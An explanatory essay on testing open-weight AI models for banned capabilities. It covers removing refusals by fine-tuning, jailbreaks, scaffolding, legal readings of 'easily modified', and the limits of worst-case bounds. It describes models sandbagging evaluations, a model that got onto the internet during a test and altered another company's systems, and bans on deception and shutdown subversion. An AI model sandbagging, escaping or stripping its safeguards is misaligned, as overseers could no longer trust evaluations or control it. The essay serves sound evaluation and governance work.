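# Testing open-weight AI models for banned capabilities

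## Open weights, safety training and bans on capabilities

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through an interface. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

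Some lawmakers and campaigners want capability bans, which would forbid AI models from having certain abilities, whether or not anyone uses them. Enforcing such a ban requires finding out what a model can do, including things it never does in ordinary use. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, makes this harder because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have helped. With open weights, a tester can remove the refusals, train the model further on hazardous material and examine its internal activity. A worst-case test uses methods like these to measure the most dangerous performance a capable adversary could get from the model.

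### What an open release hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Differences in ability between models come mostly from the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They take up 60.8 GiB and fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Training the model took 2.1 million processor-hours. Downloading it takes about an hour and a half on a 100-megabit connection.

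The numbers in a weights file aren't labelled, so nobody can look through them and find the ones that let the model write malware. Having the weights therefore doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

OpenAI did not release the training data. The card describes it briefly as trillions of text fragments, mostly on science, coding and general knowledge. As Bengio and colleagues point out, most models that people call "open source" are likewise only open-weight, since their developers withhold the training code and datasets. A few developers release more, such as those of BLOOM, who published the weights, data and code with some restrictions on use.

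A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot recall.

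### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse certain requests, including those for advice on illegal activity. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same file of numbers as everything else the model learned, so every copy includes it, and anyone who can change the numbers can change it. Casper and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that users can undo the safeguards of any model with enough further training on enough data. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data) specifically to disable the safeguards.

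System-level safeguards are programs and procedures, separate from the model, that are applied while it runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a typical set: classifiers that watch conversations in real time for particular kinds of violation, human reviewers, and the option to switch off a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) credits safety training with much of the model's resistance to adversarial prompts, and separately lists an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A copy of Grok's weights would include the trained refusals but not the filter.

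A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the user decides whether to run the filter. OpenAI acknowledges that businesses building on gpt-oss may have to recreate the protections that surround its hosted models. It calls the accompanying document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that use the model.

A developer can also intervene earlier, by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Filtering aims to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline requests but leaves most of the knowledge in place. How well filtering works is unsettled. The 2026 review by Casper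 and colleagues cites experiments in which it significantly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but also OpenAI's finding that it did little for gpt-oss.

### What each level of access lets a tester do

How much a test can show depends on what access the tester has to the model. The standard account, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), takes its main terms from software testing.

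With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. This allows the tester to run a set of exam questions, try prompts that might get around the refusals (jailbreaks), and automate the search for such prompts by trial and error. But there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. A black-box test can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but a finite number of queries can't prove that no failure exists without further assumptions. The tester also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If a closed system declines to explain how to break into a server, the tester may be unable to tell whether the model can't explain it, can but refused, or never received the request because a filter blocked it.

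White-box access means full access to the model itself: the weights, the internal activity while it runs, and the ability to train it further. Several kinds of test become possible:

- The tester can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would raise or lower the chance of a given output. A search for a successful attack then has a direction to follow.
- The tester can alter the model's internal activity directly, which may expose failures that are hard to reach by wording a prompt.
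- The tester can check whether the internal activity contains a particular piece of information, even when the model's answers do not reveal it. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.
- The tester can fine-tune the model. Earlier experiments had shown that training on a small number of examples could bring back harmful abilities that developers had tried to train away, so the 2024 paper recommends fine-tuning as a way to search for "dormant" capabilities. Another name for these is latent capabilities: abilities that a model has but does not show in ordinary use.

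The third main level, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers documents and data: the training data, code, training settings, deployment details and results of the developer's internal tests. A tester can't run the model with these materials, but can use them to trace a problem to the dataset that caused it and to aim new tests at whatever the developer didn't test. They also save labor, because choosing good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months of trials, and an outside tester without the developer's notes has to repeat those trials or use worse settings.

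A developer can also let auditors run any white-box method on its own servers without letting them copy the weights, which the 2024 paper calls "de facto white-box" access. White-box testing of a closed model is therefore possible if the developer consents. As of January 2024, however, outside audits of leading closed models had been black-box, as far as was publicly known.

An open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but usually little outside-the-box access. For example, a tester can fine-tune gpt-oss on anything but cannot check whether a given fact was in its training data.

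Testing with more access to a model does not always produce more relevant results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum for an audit, partly because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. A black-box test of a hosted system measures what users encounter, including the effects of any filters. If testers with white-box access begin by training away the refusals, they are measuring a model that the developer never offered to anyone. Which measurement matters depends on what the law forbids.

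### Bans on uses, behaviors and capabilities

A legislature that wants to prevent AI from being used to break into computer systems, for example, could write three quite different rules.

A ban on use would forbid people from breaking into computers with the help of an AI model. It binds the user, and the evidence for a violation is something a person did, so the model's ability is not in dispute. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that a system "may technically be capable" of surveillance, but that the ban is on deploying it for that purpose.

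A ban on the behavior would forbid the AI system to break into computer systems, even when a user asks it to. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists "No breaking into computer systems" among its sample rules. Evidence of a violation would be the system breaking in, whether in the world or in a test. A developer complies by building a system that reliably declines. According to the OECD site's article, the system must also keep declining when users try to trick it.

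A ban on the capability would forbid anyone to build or release a model that can break into computer systems, and the evidence of a violation would be the model's ability to do so.

A model might have expert skill at intrusion but refuse to use it under every prompt that anyone has tried. It does not violate the use ban, because nobody has broken in anywhere with its help, or the behavior ban, because it has never done what that ban forbids. Its hidden skill would worry a regulator, since someone might find a better jailbreak next month, but under these two bans the skill is only a reason to expect a violation later. Under the capability ban, the model is in violation from the day of its release, and its perfect record of refusals is no defense. By contrast, a clumsy model that attacks any server a user names, but gets into only the most weakly protected ones, violates the behavior ban and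 may well comply with the capability ban.

Latent capabilities are decisive only under a capability ban, because refusals count as compliance with a behavior ban. A tester checking for a banned capability has good reason to remove refusals, since they make the capability harder to measure.

The difference between a behavior ban and a capability ban matters more when a model's weights are open. If somebody downloads the expert model, trains away its refusals and uses it for the banned task, the modified copy violates the behavior ban. The developer can argue, with some justification, that the model it released behaved well. That defense fails under a capability ban, because the ban covers capabilities that were already in the released weights.

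The published proposals distinguish these categories less sharply. The OECD site's article and the World Economic Forum piece both divide red lines into uses and behaviors, with no separate heading for capabilities. Yet the article's first example of a behavioral red line would require systems to be "unable" to conduct public surveillance, which, read literally, is a demand about capability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, describes behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", and one of its examples would prohibit systems "capable of replicating" themselves without human authorization. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a record of an expert meeting in London, lists capabilities alongside applications and behaviors. Participants discussed a red line under which publicly deployed systems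 "must not be able to" generate child sexual abuse material. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress, the bill would cover systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. Writing "able to" in a law when "does" is meant changes what a prosecutor would have to prove.

### What a finding of breach requires

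A worst-case test alone does not establish that a model has breached a ban on a capability. A finding of breach, meaning a conclusion by whoever enforces the ban that a model has crossed the line, needs an agreed threshold, a valid test, and a link between the test result and the model as released. Testers can do much more with an open model than with a closed one, but white-box access helps meet only some of these requirements.

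The threshold is the level of performance at which the capability counts as banned, and access to the weights does not determine where it should be. The phrase "able to break into computer systems" sets no threshold, because difficulty ranges continuously from exploiting a well-known flaw in an unpatched practice server, which is a student exercise, to taking over a defended power grid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closer by specifying autonomous attacks, from start to finish, on "hardened critical infrastructure targets", but someone would still have to decide how hardened the targets must be and how often the attack must succeed. The OECD site's article suggests marking one level that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly not, then narrowing the gray area between them case by case. Participants at the London meeting doubted that this can always avoid arbitrariness.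 They were thinking of AI self-improvement, and The Future Society records the objection that progress in that area is continuous and has already begun.

A valid test produces a score that reflects the ability named in the ban. A model may score too low because it refused, or because the tester's elicitation (the effort to get its best performance by prompting, tools or further training) was poor. It may score too high because the exam questions were in its training data, or because the exam is easier than the real task. White-box access helps greatly with refusals and partly with poor elicitation, but it doesn't correct for an exam that is too easy. There is also no standard procedure yet. Casper and colleagues (2026) describe results that shift with the fine-tuning settings and the type of attack, and they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported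 adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

A worst-case test is most open to challenge on whether its result applies to the released model. Once a tester has changed the weights, the model under test is no longer the one the developer published. If a brief round of training removes the refusals and the model then breaks into a defended network, it is hard to argue that the released model lacked the skill. But if the tester had to supply thousands of worked examples of intrusion, the developer can argue that the tester taught the model to do it. Even without changing the weights, the tester may have supplied the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them once the researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook. A capability ban that relies on worst-case tests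 therefore has to set a modification budget, which limits how much money, computing power, data and skill the tester may use before the result stops being evidence about the released model.

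## What legal and policy texts count as having a banned capability

Laws and policy documents on AI rarely state how much modification to allow for when judging a model's capabilities, but their definitions usually imply an answer. A definition may refer to the model as released, with its safeguards off, after easy modification, or after any possible modification. Two regulators could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model was legal because they read "capability" differently.

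### One model under four readings

Suppose a law bans models that can break into well-defended computer networks, and sets the threshold at 10 successes on 20 test networks. A company publishes the weights of an imaginary model, Heron, which it has trained to refuse such requests. Testers try Heron in four states, with these (invented) results:

| State of Heron during the test | Networks broken into, of 20 | Over the threshold of 10? |
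|---|---|---|
| As released | 0 | No |
| Safeguards off: testers remove the refusals and teach it nothing new | 7 | No |
| After easy modification: one skilled developer fine-tunes it for a week on public data | 12 | Yes |
| After any modification: a team as well equipped as Heron's developer trains it for a year | 19 | Yes |

The "as released" reading counts a model that refuses as lacking the capability, which turns a capability ban into nearly a behavior ban. With the safeguards off, testers reduce Heron's refusals and try to leave its knowledge unchanged. This "safeguards off" reading is probably what most people mean when they say a model "can" do something.

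A critic could object that the tester taught Heron the skill behind the five extra break-ins after easy modification. The "any modification" reading needs a limit because somebody with enough computing power could overwrite all of Heron's weights with those of a stronger model of the same design. Without a limit, even a file of random numbers would count as having the banned capability, since it could be overwritten in the same way.

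For many models, the choice of reading makes little difference. If Heron had broken into 15 networks with its refusals removed, it would be over the threshold on every reading except "as released", and a regulator would not need to resolve the argument about fine-tuning. The hard cases are models that start below the threshold and cross it with modest help.

### "Easily modified" in two US texts

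President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of weights that showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if users received them with technical safeguards against misuse.

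That sentence rules out the "as released" reading. Heron's 12 break-ins would have qualified if a week of fine-tuning counted as "easy", a word the order did not define.

It also left open who must be able to modify the model easily. Suppose the company had kept Heron closed and offered no fine-tuning service. Outsiders could not have modified the weights, but the company's own staff could have done it in a week. If "easily" means easily for outsiders, Heron is in the class only because the company published the weights, but if it means easily for anyone who holds the weights, Heron is in the class whether or not the company publishes them.

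The order required companies to report to the government on how they trained such models, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in adversarial tests, but it banned nothing. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. The reporting duties were binding, but in practice they didn't depend on how anyone interpreted "easily", because they were based on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can count without testing capabilities. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the threshold was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

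Nearly the same phrase appeared in September 2026 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a proposed outright ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The summary that Sanders and Casar published before they introduced the bill defines superintelligence in two parts. One part covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such performance. The summary doesn't define "easily". The other part covers systems with "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it doesn't mention modification. On a strict reading, this part doesn't cover a model that would gain those capabilities after a week of training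 until someone does the training.

The sponsors introduced the bill itself on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the first half of the definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti gives much the same. Neither account includes the phrase about easy modification. Reporters often drop qualifiers, so this is weak evidence that the sponsors removed it. If they did, prosecutors would have to argue that a model already "has" an ability that nobody has seen until after fine-tuning, and the developer would have a much stronger reply that the tester taught it that ability.

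Another part of the bill is a more immediate concern for developers of open-weight models. The early announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, already extended the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The introduced text lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that quotes from the bill. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the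 design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

It's hard to tell whether the ban covers hidden abilities or only observed ones. "Capacity" suggests that a hidden ability could count, but Reason and Roll Call both describe the ban as covering systems that "display" the traits, which suggests that someone must have seen them. Heron as released has displayed none of them. The copy without refusals displays hacking skill on 7 of 20 networks, which may be enough, since neither account of the trait mentions a minimum score. A court would have to decide whether the copy's display counts against the original. The deception trait, by contrast, would cover nearly every model as released if read literally, because almost any chatbot will bluff if a user asks it to play a bluffing game.

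The bill's sponsors seem to think that some current models already have banned capabilities. Reason quotes their press release as stating that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories are building now. If the sponsors' description is accurate, that conclusion looks correct for at least the models they had in mind.

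Two details of the bill would burden open models more than closed ones. The first is the word "possess", which covers everyone who has downloaded Heron. If the unmodified weights count as a banned system, a hobbyist with a copy on a hard drive possesses a banned system.

The other is that criminal penalties would reach reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer that ran a worst-case test, saw Heron break into 12 networks and published the weights would look more exposed to prosecution than one that never ran the test, which gives developers a reason not to test. The bill might offset this through a licensing system, since Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The new Department of Artificial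 Intelligence could then require worst-case results as a condition of approval.

The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI avoids these difficulties because it depends on training compute rather than capability. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 order.

### A review that leaves open models out

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 takes a different approach. It uses the term "covered frontier model" and relies on a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The government's review of such models is voluntary and bans nothing. A developer can't run a classified test on its own model before release, and has little to go on if it wants to dispute the score. (Private thresholds raise a similar difficulty: OpenAI, for one, doesn't publish the scores at which its own risk levels begin.)

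MacCarthy (2026), in the opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that open-weight models are "apparently" outside the review. He describes the program as secretive and quotes no provision excluding them. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association against a different proposal, for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. In his view, the campaign "overshot its mark". He also doubts that the review is really voluntary, since companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or some other intervention.

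If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, it depends on how a company distributes a model, not on what the model can do. A closed Heron would go to the reviewers, but an open Heron with the same weights and fewer protections would not, so none of the four readings would be applied to it. MacCarthy gives a real example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. Because of a contractor's misconfiguration, it got out onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and that decision alone would exempt that version from the review.

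Defenders of the exclusion argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or by distillation (training another model on its outputs), and that safeguards are worth having even if someone can remove them.

The defenders' argument assumes the "as released" reading, under which a review tests whether the model's refusals hold. If the concern is capability, testers can remove the refusals and measure the model's underlying skill, a task better suited to a benchmark of cyber ability.

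MacCarthy would also ban models that fail their assessments, which the current program does not do. A failing score on the benchmark would then count as a finding of breach, so the government would have to announce which version of an open model it tests. A voluntary review can leave that unspecified.

### Matching the test to the attacker

"Easily" is a poor way to set a modification budget because it doesn't specify who is modifying the model. An alternative is to specify the type of attacker and give testers the same means.

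The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the Code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate these models, with methods that include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing time and access to tools. At a minimum, testers must match what realistic misusers could do in the scenario under study.

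So the score that counts for Heron depends on the scenario. It is 12 if the worry is a criminal gang with one good programmer, but could be 19 if the worry is a foreign intelligence service. The rule also makes tests tougher for open models without mentioning them, because a gang that can fine-tune Heron's published weights may be unable to fine-tune a closed model. The Code doesn't list banned capabilities. Each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk and commits not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them, so a high score triggers duties and can stop a release.

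EU rules also make someone who modifies a model its "provider", with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). As a rough test, European Commission guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This is one of the few places where a regulator has put a number on modification, but it measures computing power rather than the change in capability. The week of fine-tuning that took Heron from 7 networks to 12, and over the imaginary threshold, would use a tiny fraction of that amount, so the person who did it would not count as a provider under this test.

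The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Its recommendations are voluntary, and it goes further than any of the government texts in judging open models by what others could turn them into. A closed model can be assessed as its provider intends it to run, with refusals, system prompts and monitoring in place, but for an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a "well-resourced" actor could extract through fine-tuning. They treat evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release.

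They distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have the computing power of one machine and public fine-tuning software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, and money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

Most criminals are ordinary users, but Tse and colleagues argue that a test by a professional team doesn't exaggerate the danger, because such a team can strip out the safeguards once and publish the result for everybody else to download. This is a good argument, and it also makes the word "easily" in the US texts hard to apply. Modifying Heron takes a skilled developer a week, but once somebody has published a modified version, other users only need the time it takes to download it.

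But the attacker they chose, who has a developer's resources, could probably train a model like Heron from scratch, so the 19 break-ins may be better evidence of the attacker's abilities than of what the published weights contribute. Tse and colleagues address this with a separate analysis of marginal risk, which compares the model with existing tools and closed models. If the same ability is already cheap and easy to get, they count the added risk as minimal. They use a simpler evaluation for models well below the best closed ones. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for a developer's decision to publish, but normally not for applying a capability ban, because a model that crosses the threshold is in breach even if other models crossed it first.

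### How much lower the threshold should be

The framework also calls for lower thresholds for open models, on the grounds that nobody can monitor their users, cut off those who misuse them or choose who gets access. It gives no figures. In one passage the thresholds "may need to sit lower", and in another an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of "as-released" capability than a closed one. The thresholds may be raised over time if the open-source community proves good at finding threats.

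Tse and colleagues presumably use "as-released" to mean the capability underneath a model's refusals, since Heron as released refuses and scores zero, which no threshold is low enough to catch. But a lower threshold and a worst-case measurement partly allow for the same danger. A regulator could test Heron with its safeguards off and compare its score of 7 with a reduced threshold of, say, 6. Or it could test what a well-resourced team can extract and compare that score of 19 with the original threshold of 10. Comparing the 19 with the 6 would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Some reduction might still be fair on top of a worst-case test, since the lack of monitoring is a separate problem from what fine-tuning adds. The framework doesn't divide the margin between the two, and anyone turning it into law would have to.

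The thresholds depend on the outside world too. Tse and colleagues weigh a model's capability, likely users and deployment conditions against the resilience of the society it is released into, including its network defenses and screening of DNA orders. The same model could therefore be over the threshold this year and under it next year, after hospitals and power companies have patched their systems. This approach makes sense for managing risk, but it would be hard to defend as the basis for a ban, since a developer could test Heron perfectly and still not know whether publishing it was legal.

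The assessment places a model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone, where its developer can publish the weights in full, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and likely modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or staggers the release. A model enters the red zone if it crosses red lines that the framework takes from a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, and the developer then suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so the framework relies on measures by hosting sites and other companies.

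Z.AI staggered the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an interface. It published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until then, a bad result could still have changed the decision to publish them.

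## What a worst-case test can prove in principle

A capability ban with a modification budget comes down to one number. Let M be the weights of a released model and B the budget. C(M, B) is then the best score on the agreed test that anyone could reach by starting from M and making any modification that B allows. Modifications here include better prompts and added tools as well as further training. A score means the average that a modified model would get over many runs, so one lucky run doesn't count. If S(m(M)) is the score of M after modification m, then:

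C(M, B) = the maximum of S(m(M)) over every m within B

The model is in breach if C(M, B) reaches the threshold. C(M, B) is never below the released model's score, because leaving the model unmodified always fits within the budget. A bigger budget never lowers C(M, B), because every modification that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. The four readings of "capability" are in effect four choices of B.

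Nobody can calculate C(M, B) directly, so a tester tries some modifications, say 30, and reports the best result. Measurement error aside, that result is a lower bound on C(M, B), because C(M, B) is the maximum over a set that includes those 30.

### One success against many failures

Suppose the threshold is 60. If 29 of the 30 modified models score under 50 and the other scores 65, then C(M, B) is at least 65 and the model is in breach, regardless of the 29 lower scores. If the best of the 30 scores 50, then C(M, B) is at least 50. The real maximum could still be 51 or 95, so this result doesn't show whether the model is in breach.

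Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as a basic limit on testing, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full capabilities. In their main example, from cybersecurity, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws known as buffer overflows on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then left the model's weights unchanged but gave it a better scaffold (software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work). With that scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several.

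A low score would prove that a capability is absent only if the search had covered nearly everything in B, which no realistic budget allows. A vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments gives 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 fragments, far more than the number of particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). Searching through the possible changes to the weights is no easier. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive", since even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and training algorithm. Research has also concentrated on fine-tuning, and much less on alternatives such as pruning (deleting some of the weights) or merging two models.

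A regulator could get an exact answer by making B very small. If the rules fully specify ten modifications, a tester can run all ten, and the best score is C(M, B) by definition. But attackers can use modifications that aren't on the list, and those might produce a higher score.

Low scores are still evidence, though not proof. When Che and colleagues ran 11 different attacks on a set of related models, three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. So if a varied set of attacks all fail, that is some reason to expect the next one to fail too. How far the scores fall below the threshold also matters. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, calls for a large margin when the argument is that a model lacks an ability, because later improvements in scaffolding are hard to rule out. If the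 threshold is 60, a best score of 8 is far more reassuring than one of 55. The size of the margin is a matter of judgment, and no margin would have been large enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's rise of 95 percentage points.

The choice of tests can also leave the lower bound too low. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models testing programs mathematically, advises testers to split their effort between the highest level of ability they have seen and more severe abilities. Otherwise their estimate may fall far behind what models can do.

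Testers don't need to find the upper limit of a model's capabilities to rule out misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test could in principle rule it out if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous capabilities, for example because only the testers could fine-tune the model. Publishing the weights removes that advantage. Attackers also have more time, since they can keep trying after the release with methods invented since the tests.

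Many developers of open models haven't searched very hard for banned capabilities. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none.

Even a very thorough search of prompts could miss a capability if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. As a rough analogy, somebody with normal color vision can pass as color-blind by giving the same answers for red cards as for green ones. A color-blind person can't pass as having normal vision if the examiner tries enough pairs, because the red and green cards look alike to them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this. A model that can distinguish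 everything its evaluator can is able to act as though it distinguishes less, while a model that confuses two inputs can't act as though it distinguishes them. Questioning a model can therefore show that it draws a distinction, but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates.

The proof is idealized because it assumes that a model can work out any reply for which it has the information. It also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

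### What access to the weights adds

White-box access lets a tester try more modifications. Adding modifications can't reduce the best result found, so the lower bound can rise but not fall.

This holds only if testers use the new methods as well as the old ones. Che and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The model scored 70% without any attack, 75% with the best prompt attack and 71% with the best tampering attack. Testers who had used only tampering attacks would have reported 71% instead of 75%.

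But white-box access doesn't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Fine-tuning a model on one dataset doesn't show what fine-tuning on another would have done. Examining the model's internal activity has a similar limit. Testers often use a probe, a small program that reads a particular kind of information from that activity. Mahran shows that if a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, the reading can't establish which one the model is in. A blank reading may therefore mean only that the probe is too coarse.

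In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues seem to promise more. They write that ordinary tests can indicate only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, whereas tampering simulations "provide tighter upper bounds". They cite Che and colleagues, who make a narrower claim.

Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose makers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score at least as much as the best prompt attack. They then tried further prompt attacks that came from the UK AI Security Institute and that most of the research team had no access to. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

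So a fine-tuning score usually overestimates what prompts alone can achieve, at least for versions of this one small model. That makes it useful for assessing a closed model whose users can only type prompts, though the exceptions show that it isn't a strict upper bound even then. Attackers can also fine-tune an open model, so there the score is one more lower bound on what attackers could reach, because a better choice of data might have raised it. The framework's phrase is therefore roughly right for a closed model but wrong for the open models that the framework is about. Che and colleagues' own term, "conservative estimates", is more accurate.

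### How a high score can mislead

A single score above the threshold proves a breach only if the score is valid, and worst-case tests can produce false findings in several ways.

A tester who fine-tunes a model on hacking exercises may include some that closely resemble the test. The model could then pass from memory. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, reviews how test material leaks into training. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test questions misses paraphrased ones and can miss datasets derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak without any of the questions entering the training data, if developers keep checking their work against the same questions. Worst-case testers do this when they try 30 modifications and keep whichever scores best.

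The remedy is to hold back some tasks and not use them to train the model or to choose between modifications. Checking that these tasks really are separate from the rest takes work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks.

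Held-out tasks also have to be related to the training tasks without being too similar. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, explains that a model trained on the exact procedure the test requires may improve merely by reusing a template. But if the training is unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that the training didn't help. GDPevo's training tasks each teach some of the rules of a simulated business, and its test tasks combine those rules in new ways. A hacking test could do the same with techniques and networks.

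A worst-case test reports the highest score among several modifications of a model, so it is more likely than a single test to produce a false finding by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 55% and the threshold is 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the model will score 60% or above by luck about 18% of the time. If the tester tries ten modifications, none of which changes the true score, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 60% is about 87%. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because errors on the same questions tend to overlap. Running the best-scoring modification again on 100 fresh questions reduces the risk of a false finding to 18%, and using 1,000 fresh questions reduces it to below one in a thousand.

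Testers should repeat the training as well as the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets. Its accuracy on one math test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. C(M, B) allows the attacker to choose the best data, so this variation isn't in itself an error. But if only one of several datasets takes a model over the threshold, testers should check that dataset for overlap with the test before reporting a breach.

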